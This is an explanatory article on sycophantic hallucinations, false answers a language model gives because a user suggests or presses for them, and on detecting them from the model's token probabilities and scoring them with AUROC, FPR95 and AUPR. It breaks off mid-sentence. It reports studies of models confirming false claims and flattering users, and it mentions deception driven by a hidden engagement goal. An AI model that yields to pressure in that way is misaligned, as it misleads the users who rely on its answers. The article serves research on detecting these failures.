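# Detecting sycophantic hallucinations in language models from the model's own uncertainty

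## What is a sycophantic hallucination, and what does it mean to detect one?

A sycophantic hallucination is a false answer that a language model gives because the user suggested it or pressed for it. The term combines hallucination and sycophancy. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported answer that the model presents as true. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor what the user says or seems to want over accuracy.

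Detecting a sycophantic hallucination means judging an answer suspicious without first looking up the truth. The detectors that need the least extra computation use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words as it writes, and treat low confidence as a sign of error. This method has an obvious weakness when the error came from the user, because the model computes those probabilities partly from the user's words.

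### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary $V$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ of the answer and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, then

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}))}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\text{logit}(v \mid x, y_{<t}))}$$

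The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a token that ends the answer. It can always take the likeliest token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps, by the chain rule that Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models*, use to define a language model:

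$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has begun its answer with "The capital of Australia is". It might put a probability of 0.90 on "Canberra" and 0.06 on "Sydney" (invented numbers). Now the user adds "I'm quite sure it's Sydney" to the question. The model's parameters stay the same, but $x$ changes, and every probability depends on $x$. If "Sydney" now gets 0.70, the likeliest answer is wrong, and the model gives it with fair confidence. The formula does not distinguish a claim that needs checking from evidence that the answer should use. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) makes the general point that small changes in a prompt can shift the distribution drastically, and that for the model there is no single correct answer, only answers with different probabilities.

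### The terms, on one example

In an example from *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a user asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the system confirms it. A neutral prompt asks for the capital without that claim, and a pressured prompt includes it. A model that answers "Canberra" to the neutral prompt and "Sydney" to the pressured one has produced a sycophantic hallucination. If it answers "Sydney" to both, it has hallucinated, but the user's claim may not have caused the error.

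| Answer to the neutral prompt | Answer when the user insists on Sydney | What the pair shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | Canberra | The model resists the suggestion |
| Canberra | Sydney | A sycophantic hallucination |
| Sydney | Sydney | A hallucination that the user happens to share |
| Canberra | Melbourne | An induced error, though not agreement with the user |

An induced error is a wrong answer caused by misleading content in the prompt, such as a false sentence in a news article that the user pastes in. A sycophantic hallucination is an induced error in which the misleading content is the user's own view or wish.

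This usage is close to the early definition of sycophancy in the literature. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who described sycophancy as a tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. They built on work by Perez and colleagues, who had noticed models repeating back a user's preferred answers.

### How the wrong answer gets into the prompt

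In the simplest case, the user states the false claim along with the question, as in the Sydney example. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's answer with its answer to the same question when the user states no position. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, calls this test belief injection.

The user can also challenge the model after it has answered. The model answers "Canberra", the user objects, and the test records whether the model gives way. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses dialogues of this kind, in which the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. The researchers chose this design because it fixes the assistant's earlier position, which makes a capitulation easy to recognise. They then had GPT-5 label each conversation as sycophantic,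 non-sycophantic or neither. One weakness is that a correction already in the transcript does not prove that the model would have given it unprompted. The timing of the challenge seems to matter too. Ye and colleagues cite Kim and Khashabi (2025), who found that models were more likely to endorse a conflicting answer when it came as a user's follow-up than when both answers appeared side by side.

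A user does not even have to hold an opinion. RRV, Tyagi and colleagues (2024), in *Chaos with Keywords*, asked five models to write a factual statement from a handful of keywords, such as "Lionel Messi, 2014 FIFA World Cup, Golden Boot". Messi did not win the Golden Boot, the award for top scorer, at that tournament, but all five models wrote that he did. Over 500 misleading keyword sets, the share of true statements ran from 8.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat to 51.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With 50 sets of keywords that did belong together it was 80 to 88%. (Google's Gemini model did the fact-checking, and its verdicts agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 100.)

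Those two percentages come from different keywords, so part of the gap could reflect harder subject matter. To address this better, a smaller check in the same study took 20 of the misleading sets and asked the models direct questions, such as who won the Golden Boot in 2014. Every model had the relevant knowledge for at least 13 of the 20 questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had it for all of them, so ignorance cannot explain most of the false statements. The models date from 2023 and the percentages are out of date, but the design still raises a question of definition. Someone who asks for a sentence linking three keywords has implied that a link exists, and it is hard to say whether a model that supplies one is siding with the user or just following the instruction. These cases are clearly "induced errors", but they are "sycophantic hallucinations", the study's own phrase, only if going along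 with an implied wish counts as sycophancy.

Shangguan, Dong and colleagues (2025) study much the same failure in *Exploring and Mitigating Fawning Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. They define a fawning hallucination as false information that a model generates because the prompt contains an explicit view or preference. They asked six models whether film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp were positive or negative. One version of the pressured prompt added "I'm pretty sure it's positive" (or "negative"), always against the true label. Another attributed invented details to the review and asked whether we could conclude from them that the sentiment was positive. They also extended TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by putting "It is said that" and a wrong answer before each question.

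The results differ greatly between models. On the IMDB reviews, one confident sentence from the user lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 93.30% to 35.95%, far below the 50% expected by chance, as one would expect if the model mostly repeated the user's label. Llama-3-70B's accuracy only fell from 94.85% to 94.15%. Since the reviews were the same under both prompts, the added words caused the drop, not the difficulty of the reviews. As with the keywords, though, only some of these prompts express a user's view. For example, "It is said that" reports hearsay.

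Prompts also differ in induction strength, or how strongly they push the model towards the wrong answer. They range from a tentative guess to a confident claim backed by authority or argument. Shangguan and colleagues varied induction strength by changing the number of invented details. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the Yelp reviews fell from 97.25% with no invented details to 75.15% with one, 66.30% with two and 57.10% with three.

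### A kind of hallucination, or a separate failure?

Researchers disagree on how sycophancy relates to hallucination. RRV and colleagues regard sycophancy as a type of hallucination that conflicts with facts. Ye and colleagues list a paper by Li and colleagues (2025), on models that take images as well as text, that defines sycophancy as a "prevalent hallucination". *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) instead describes a line of work that attributes hallucinations in such models to sycophantic behaviour.

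*Epistemic Traps* (2026) goes further and argues that sycophancy and hallucination are formally the same problem. In both, the system pursues an easily observed stand-in for its real objective because its internal model cannot distinguish the two. Sycophancy substitutes agreement for honesty, and hallucination substitutes fluency or confidence for factual accuracy. This may correctly explain where both failures come from, but they could still look different in the model's outputs, and a detector has access only to those outputs or, at most, the activations.

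The review by Ye and colleagues suggests that sycophancy is not simply a subtype of hallucination. They classify sycophantic behaviours by whether the output responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so explicitly or through framing, omission and tone. Of the 70 papers, 44 cover models that contradict a correct answer in favour of a user's error. But 30 cover explicit agreement with opinions and values, 12 explicit praise of the user's abilities or work, and 11 explicit endorsement of the user's emotions (a paper can count more than once). Under this classification, excessive praise for a mediocre poem is sycophantic, even though it may contain no factual claim that could be false.

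Because "sycophancy" covers so many behaviours, benchmarks can give conflicting rankings. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models yield to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social validation in advice-giving. Experts also disagree about the term. When Ye and colleagues asked 106 of them to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were, the ratings varied a good deal from one expert to another (the reliability of a single rater was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect). The behaviour with the highest average rating was changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back. This is the behaviour that matters for sycophantic hallucination, so the dispute over the term is mostly about less central cases.

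Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, treat hallucination and sycophancy as two kinds of "behavioural deception", their term for misleading output that arises as a side effect of training, without evidence of a goal behind it. This seems the more useful picture. The two categories overlap but neither contains the other, and sycophantic hallucinations are the outputs that belong to both.

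### Why one wrong answer is not enough

Shi and colleagues give an example that shows why an answer alone isn't enough to label it a sycophantic hallucination. A model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model could give this same answer for three different reasons. It may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible completion. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user's apparent belief because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief helps it achieve.

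The standard way to separate sycophancy from ignorance is to also ask the model the same question in a neutral prompt. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) writes $c$ for the user's claim, $y$ for the model's answer and $y^*$ for the truth, and defines sycophantic agreement as $y = c$ with $c \neq y^*$. For example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. A model that cannot subtract could also meet this condition, so the paper keeps only items that the model can demonstrably answer correctly under a neutral prompt, to avoid mistaking ignorance or uncertainty for sycophancy.

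A single neutral answer is weaker evidence if the system samples at random, because a model that assigns probability 0.55 to "Canberra" and 0.45 to "Sydney" will often answer the neutral prompt correctly and the pressured one wrongly by chance. Sampling each prompt repeatedly, or directly comparing the probabilities under the two prompts, helps distinguish these chance differences from the effect of pressure.

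A clean pair of prompts shows that the added words caused the error, but mentioning Sydney might have been enough, whoever mentioned it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that tests using "Are you sure?" or misleading keywords are not distinct from ordinary robustness tests, which check whether an answer survives changes in the prompt. They would reserve "sycophancy" for studies that measure how people perceive the responses, and otherwise prefer a term like "agreeableness bias". That is probably too strict for factual questions, where a third prompt can help show whether it matters that the user made the claim. Natan and Tsur (2026), whose paper Ye and colleagues review, pose factual questions as bets, either between the user and a friend or between two friends. They found bias in every model but sycophancy in only some, and the results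 also reflected a preference for whatever came last in the prompt.

In real use there is usually no neutral prompt, only what the user typed, so Shangguan and colleagues had the model rewrite each pressured prompt into a neutral one. On the Yelp reviews with three invented details, this raised Llama-2-7B's score from 57.10% to 75.55%, still well below the 97.25% it scored on the original neutral question. Their full method, which also steers the model away from the logits produced by the pressured prompt, added about one point.

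### Two things a detector might find

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and flags every answer whose score exceeds a threshold. In the invented example above, the score could be one minus the probability of the city's name, so "Canberra" under the neutral prompt scores 0.10 and "Sydney" under pressure scores 0.30. A threshold of 0.20 flags only "Sydney", 0.40 flags neither answer, and 0.05 flags both.

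A detector can be meant to find all wrong answers or only those that are wrong because of the user. In the table of paired answers, the first kind should flag every "Sydney", while the second should flag it only where the model answered "Canberra" to the neutral question. The difference affects how to correct the answer. If the user's claim caused the error, asking again without the claim may be enough, but a model that gets the capital wrong even then needs an outside source.

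Scores built on the model's uncertainty are suited to the first target, detecting wrong answers whatever their cause. A low probability can suggest that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show where the uncertainty came from. The meaning of a study's results therefore depends on how the researchers chose the questions. If they keep only questions that the model reliably answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as Vennemeyer and colleagues do, nearly every wrong answer under pressure is induced by the user, and the two targets coincide. Without that filter, the wrong answers also include questions that the model never knew, and a detector can score well by catching those while missing the ones where the user changed the model's answer.

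## What do maximum token probability, perplexity and entropy measure?

Maximum token probability, perplexity and token entropy each summarize an answer as one number, calculated from the next-token probabilities that the model computes while writing it. They differ in which of these probabilities they use at each step. Below, $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $v$ at step $t$, given the prompt and the answer so far, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

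### The three formulas

Maximum token probability takes the probability of the likeliest token at each step and averages over the steps:

$$\text{MTP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max_{v} p_t(v)$$

*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this version in a comparison of methods for judging answers without labels or outside tools. A high MTP means confidence, so the detector's score is 1 − MTP.

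Perplexity uses the token that actually appears in the answer, $y_t$, whether or not it was the likeliest:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t(y_t)\right)$$

The sum is the logarithm of the whole answer's probability. Dividing by $N$ makes it a per-token average, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 1 means every token had probability 1. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

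Some papers leave out the exponential. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) still calls the result perplexity, while *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) calls it the mean negative log-likelihood and uses it as a stand-in for perplexity. Leaving out the exponential changes the values but not the ranking of the answers, because the exponential always increases with its input.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) notes that perplexity usually covers both the prompt and the response, but computes it over the response alone so that differences between prompts don't distort the comparison. This restriction is essential for sycophancy. If perplexity included the prompt that pressures the model, it would partly measure how predictable the user's words were.

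Token entropy measures how widely the probability is spread at a step:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

The entropy $H_t$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The usual score for an answer is the mean of $H_t$ over its tokens.

The scores also need different access to the model. Perplexity needs only the probability of the chosen token at each step, and maximum token probability needs that of the most likely token. Entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which can mean tens of thousands of numbers per step. An API may return only the top few log-probabilities. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) handle this by computing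 entropy over the top $k$ tokens, and their tests include API-only models such as GPT-4.1. This truncated entropy can't exceed $\log k$ and doesn't reflect how the model spreads probability among the remaining tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose the model writes a three-token answer by taking the most likely token each time, and the three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95 (all numbers are invented). The average maximum token probability is 0.783. The negative logarithms of the probabilities are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.051, which average 0.283, so the perplexity is $\exp(0.283)$, or about 1.33.

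These probabilities alone don't determine the entropy, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. At the middle step, the other 0.5 could all belong to one token, giving the distribution (0.5, 0.5), or be split between two, giving (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The maximum probability and the chosen token's probability are both 0.5 in either case, but the entropy is about 0.69 nats in the first and 1.03 nats in the second.

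| Score | Two candidates at the middle step | Three candidates at the middle step | Needs at each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average maximum token probability | 0.783 | 0.783 | The likeliest token's probability |
| Perplexity | 1.33 | 1.33 | The chosen token's probability |
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.41 | 0.52 | The full distribution |

The entropies in the table assume that the leftover probability at the first and last steps goes to a single other token.

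### What the scores assume

Using any of these three scores to detect hallucinations assumes that a model about to give a wrong answer spreads its probability over several tokens. Villani and colleagues explain why this might be true. When the training data supports an answer well, the context concentrates probability on a few plausible tokens. When the model is making something up, the context constrains the next token less, so the distribution flattens and entropy rises.

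What the probabilities directly measure, though, is how predictable the next piece of text is. This can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. A model asked for the capital of Australia might put 0.5 on starting with "Canberra" and 0.5 on starting with "The", as in "The capital is Canberra". The entropy at that step is 0.69 nats even if the model would name the right city either way. (Semantic entropy, which a later section covers, tries to remove this kind of spread by grouping sampled answers by meaning.)

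The opposite case, a confident error, is worse for a detector. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small language models on invented biographies in which a person's surname predicted facts such as their birth city. They found that hallucination detectors, including perplexity and entropy scores, performed worse as the link between surname and fact got stronger, because the models guessed confidently from the surname. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise warn that models can stay highly confident while hallucinating. So the assumption that models are less certain when they are wrong holds only for some errors, and a user's suggestion could also make it fail.

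### When two scores give the same ranking

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the chosen token's probability is the maximum probability. Perplexity is then the exponential of the average negative log of the maximum probability, and the two measures must rank answers identically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define perplexity with the maximum probability instead of the chosen token's probability, which makes no difference because they decode greedily.

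The equivalence holds only when the logarithms of the maximum probabilities are averaged. A plain average can disagree with perplexity. For example, the answer above (0.9, 0.5, 0.95) has an average of 0.783 and a perplexity of 1.33, while an answer whose three tokens all have probability 0.77 has an average of 0.770 and a perplexity of 1.30. The second answer is more suspicious judged by its lower average, but less suspicious judged by its lower perplexity. The two measures disagree because a single low value has more effect on the average once logarithms are taken. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers a plain average by as much as a drop from 0.9 to 0.5, but it adds almost three times as much to the negative log.

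In practice, the two scores seem to disagree little. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report results averaged over seven models, in which the scores differ by less than half a percentage point of AUROC (a measure of how well a score separates right from wrong answers) in each of four domains. A paper that reports both scores has therefore not tested two independent signals.

If the system samples at random instead, the scores can diverge much more. Suppose it draws the third candidate, with probability 0.2, at the middle step of the example, and the other steps stay the same. Perplexity rises from 1.33 to 1.80 because it depends on the probability of the drawn token. Maximum token probability and entropy don't change, because they depend only on the distribution.

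Entropy and maximum probability also give the same ranking when there are only two possible answers. If their probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises from 0.5 to 1. This applies to yes/no questions and to the positive-or-negative reviews of Shangguan and colleagues, if the researchers score only the step where the model picks the label and the two labels together have nearly all the probability. With three or more candidates, the rankings can differ, as the (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) example showed.

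### Mean, minimum or product

Averaging is only one way to combine the steps. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) lists nine baseline scores that all come from the log-probabilities of a single run, among them the average, maximum and sum of the token entropies, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the minimum token probability. The geometric mean is 1 divided by the perplexity, so both rank answers by confidence in the same order. The minimum probability and maximum entropy can give a different ranking, because each uses only the worst token score in the answer. In the worked example, the minimum probability is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the other two tokens were certain.

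Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses 1 minus this product, computed over the tokens of a single claim, and calls it "maximum probability". This differs from the average maximum token probability above, and the similar names cause confusion in this literature. The abbreviation "MSP" can mean either maximum softmax probability, for the most likely token at one step, or maximum sequence probability, for the most likely whole answer. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) and Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, both use it for the sequence version. Wang, Zhang and colleagues test the softmax version and write the name out in full. The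 survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "maximum token log-probability" to refer to the least likely token in the sentence, presumably because that token has the largest negative log-probability.

The sequence version is also hard to compute, because finding the most likely whole answer would require searching a huge number of answers. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee finding it. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuations have probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.30, although the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* nonetheless reports, citing Aichberger and colleagues, that the greedy answer's probability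 takes little compute and works very well as an estimate in practice.

The best way to combine token scores probably depends on the text. In preliminary experiments for the fact-checking paper, the highest token entropy in a claim did noticeably better than the average or the minimum, and generally slightly better than perplexity. Villani and colleagues argue that the average and the maximum carry separate information. For example, two answers with token entropies of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1.2) have the same mean, but the second has one very uncertain step. Their score compares a new answer with the token entropies of answers known to be sound. It is the geometric mean of the share of those entropies below the new answer's mean and the share below its maximum. If 80% of the reference entropies lie below 0.4 and 97% below 1.2 (again invented numbers), the first answer scores 0.80 and the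 second scores 0.88.

### The effect of length

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.60, and forty have 0.13, although the model was equally confident at each step. A detector based on the whole answer's probability will therefore tend to flag long answers.

Perplexity and mean entropy divide by the output's length, which should correct for its effect but tends to overcorrect. Vashurin and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B's outputs for translation, summarisation and school mathematics problems, using 2,000 items from each dataset. As outputs got longer, the uncertainty score based on sequence probability rose, while perplexity and mean token entropy mostly fell. In translation, quality hardly depended on length, so the scores there can't have fallen because longer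 translations were better. One likely explanation is that later tokens follow more text, which narrows down what comes next.

Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from it, then using the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This suits translation, but in other tasks length is related to quality. Longer solutions to the mathematics problems were more often wrong, and longer summaries were slightly better. For those tasks they fit a second line, from length to quality, and use it to restore the part of the trend that reflects quality. Fitting the second line requires outputs of known quality, while unlabelled outputs are enough for the first. They report consistent improvements, even over scores that already divide by length.

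In sycophancy tests, a change in a score under pressure is therefore ambiguous if the replies also change length. If a user's claim leads the model to write a longer reply, with an apology and some elaboration, perplexity may fall for that reason alone.

### Why a long agreeable reply hides the error

A sycophantic reply is more likely to agree with the user, restate the claim in a full sentence and add some related facts than to give only the name of a city. Most of those tokens are easy to predict, and an average gives each of them the same weight as the one token that makes the reply false.

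With greedy decoding, the false word in a wrong 40-token reply might have probability 0.30 and the other 39 tokens 0.98 each, while every token in a correct reply of the same length might have probability 0.95.

| Score | Wrong reply | Correct reply | Which looks more suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average maximum token probability | 0.963 | 0.950 | The correct one |
| Perplexity | 1.051 | 1.053 | The correct one |
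| Product of the probabilities | 0.136 | 0.129 | The correct one |
| Lowest token probability | 0.30 | 0.95 | The wrong one |

On its own, the false word has a perplexity of 3.33, which would stand out immediately. Taking the minimum over all tokens picks up the false word here, but it also flags long replies for harmless choices of wording, because they contain many points where the model could equally well have phrased something differently. If 2% of tokens are such points, a 10-token reply has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-token reply has an 87% chance.

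*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) gives direct evidence that the signal is concentrated in very few tokens. It measures how well each token's score separates hallucinated tokens from sound ones in RAGTruth, a corpus of answers from three Llama-2 chat models and a Mistral model in which annotators marked the exact words that were hallucinated. For the first token of a hallucinated passage, entropy and perplexity reached an AUROC close to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. For later tokens in the same passage, every score was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so even an average over only the hallucinated tokens typically combines one informative token with five or more that carry almost no information. Entropy identified the first token best, but its performance varied a lot between responses. The hallucinations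 were not produced under pressure from a user, and the annotations involve some subjective judgement.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) notes a mechanism that explains this pattern: a model can produce a token with low confidence, condition on it, and then be highly confident in the erroneous tokens that follow. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1 8B was asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait and answered a falcon (the correct answer is gloves and a dagger). Once "falcon" is in the text, a further sentence about the bird could be fluent and predictable. The paper's method therefore carries part of each token's confidence over to the next, so that low confidence in an early token also lowers the scores of later ones.

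One solution is to score only the words that contain the answer. The fact-checking paper does this by scoring one claim at a time. *Why Don't You Know?* shortens the reply, with a prompt that asks for a single sentence and forbids introductions. Restricting the score matters even more for models without instruction training. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* reports that these models often keep generating further questions until they reach the length limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead score whole replies of up to 2,048 tokens, including the step-by-step reasoning, and describe long solutions as a major limit on these methods.

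But scoring only the answer words can also miss the uncertain step. Suppose that, after the user insists on Sydney, the model puts 0.55 on opening with "You're right" and 0.45 on opening with "Actually". It opens with "You're right", and "Sydney" then has a probability of 0.97. A score for the city's name alone would show high confidence, even though the model was almost evenly split on how to begin. The same can happen in step-by-step reasoning, where the text before the final answer may already have settled it. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* offers the related hypothesis that most of the signal it looks for is in the first generated token. So for sycophantic replies, it seems safer to record the scores for every token and compare several ways of combining them than to choose one in advance.

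### Temperature scaling and energy

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a $T$ above 1 flattens it. This never changes which token is most likely, but it can change how answers rank against each other. For example, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) have the same maximum probability. At $T = 0.7$, the value that Wang, Zhang and colleagues use, the first stays the same but the second becomes roughly (0.57, 0.28, 0.15). The second now looks more confident by maximum probability, even though its entropy is still higher. The temperature used for scoring is separate from the one used for sampling, so a study should report both.

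Energy skips the softmax and works on the logits, here written $z_v$:

$$E = -T \log \sum_{v \in V} \exp(z_v / T)$$

Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which the other scores ignore. Researchers mainly use energy to detect inputs unlike the training data, and Chatterjee and colleagues explain that higher energy suggests a less likely input. But a model can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary input, such as a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

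## What do AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR measure, and why can they disagree?

To test an uncertainty score, researchers label a set of answers right or wrong and check whether the wrong ones get higher uncertainty. AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR are three ways to measure how well the score separates the two groups. All three depend only on how the score ranks the answers, but they emphasize different parts of the ranking, so one detector can do better than another on one metric and worse on a different one.

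### Catches and false alarms

Suppose a test set contains ten answers, four wrong (W) and six right (R), and two detectors rank them from most to least suspicious.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | W | W | W | R | R | R | R | R | W | R |
| Detector B | R | W | W | W | R | W | R | R | R | R |

The wrong answers are the positive class, the kind of answer that the detector should find. Any threshold divides the ten answers into true positives (TP, wrong and flagged), false positives (FP, right but flagged), false negatives (FN, wrong but not flagged) and true negatives (TN, right and not flagged). Three ratios follow from these counts:

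$$\text{TPR} = \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong.

If each detector flags its top four answers, each flags three wrong answers and one right one. At this threshold, both have a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.17. If each flags only its top three, A has a precision of 1 and B has a precision of 0.67.

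Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, would be a poor summary of a detector's performance because a detector can score highly by always guessing the more common class (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). If 5% of the answers are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is correct 95% of the time.

### The three metrics

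Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives a series of true and false positive rates. Plotting them against each other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_W > s_R) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_W = s_R)$$

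The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A's first three wrong answers each rank above all six right ones and its last ranks above only one, for a total of 19 correctly ordered pairs. B's four wrong answers rank above five, five, five and four right ones, which is also 19 pairs. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 19/24, or 0.79. A random score gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1.

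FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the wrong answers, so lower is better. A random score flags right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its FPR95 is about 0.95. With only four wrong answers, catching 95% means catching all four. For A, this requires flagging everything down to place 9, including five of the six right answers, so its FPR95 is 0.83. For B, it requires flagging everything down to place 6, including two right answers, so its FPR95 is 0.33.

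AUPR, which some papers write as AUPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each wrong answer, and take the average:

$$\text{AUPR}_A = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{1}+\tfrac{2}{2}+\tfrac{3}{3}+\tfrac{4}{9}\right) = 0.86, \qquad \text{AUPR}_B = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{4}{6}\right) = 0.65$$

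A higher AUPR is better. The chance level is the base rate, the share of wrong answers in the set, which is 0.40 here, because answers flagged at random are wrong at that rate on average.

| Metric | Detector A | Detector B | Chance | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.5 | Higher |
| FPR95 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.95 | Lower |
| AUPR | 0.86 | 0.65 | Base rate (0.40) | Higher |

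These metrics come from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined that term. They used AUROC and AUPR to measure how well a classifier's maximum softmax probability, the precursor of maximum token probability, identified both unfamiliar inputs and the classifier's own mistakes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) added the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). Detecting a language model's wrong answers is closer to finding a classifier's mistakes than to recognising unfamiliar inputs, but researchers have kept all three metrics.

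### Which detector is better?

Which detector is better depends on what happens to the flagged answers. A is better for someone with time to check only three answers, because its top three are all wrong, while B's top three include a false alarm. Someone who needs to find every error should prefer B, because finding all four takes six checks with B and nine with A.

The choice between A and B also depends on what happens to a flagged answer. If the system reruns the question without the user's claim, a false alarm does little harm and B is probably the better choice. If a human expert reviews the answer, each false alarm takes up the expert's time, so A may be better.

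A has the higher AUPR because precision is most sensitive to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where few answers have been flagged and each mistake is a larger share of them. FPR95 depends on a single threshold near the other end of the ranking. If the last wrong answer in A's ranking moved from place 9 to place 4, A's FPR95 would drop from 0.83 to 0. AUROC counts every misordered pair equally, including pairs that only matter at thresholds nobody would use.

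Liang and colleagues' results include a more extreme disagreement. They tested whether the maximum softmax probability of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, could separate those photographs from images of random noise. Its AUROC was 0.843, well above chance. But the threshold that let through 95% of the photographs also let through 99.2% of the noise images, which is worse than chance. This could happen if nearly all the noise images had similar confidence scores, below those of most photographs but above those of the least confident 5%. When photographs from another collection replaced the noise, the AUROC was lower (0.722), but fewer of the unfamiliar images got through (79.2%).

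### The effect of the base rate

AUROC and FPR95 are built from rates within each class, so adding more wrong answers with the same spread of scores doesn't change them. Precision mixes the two classes. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

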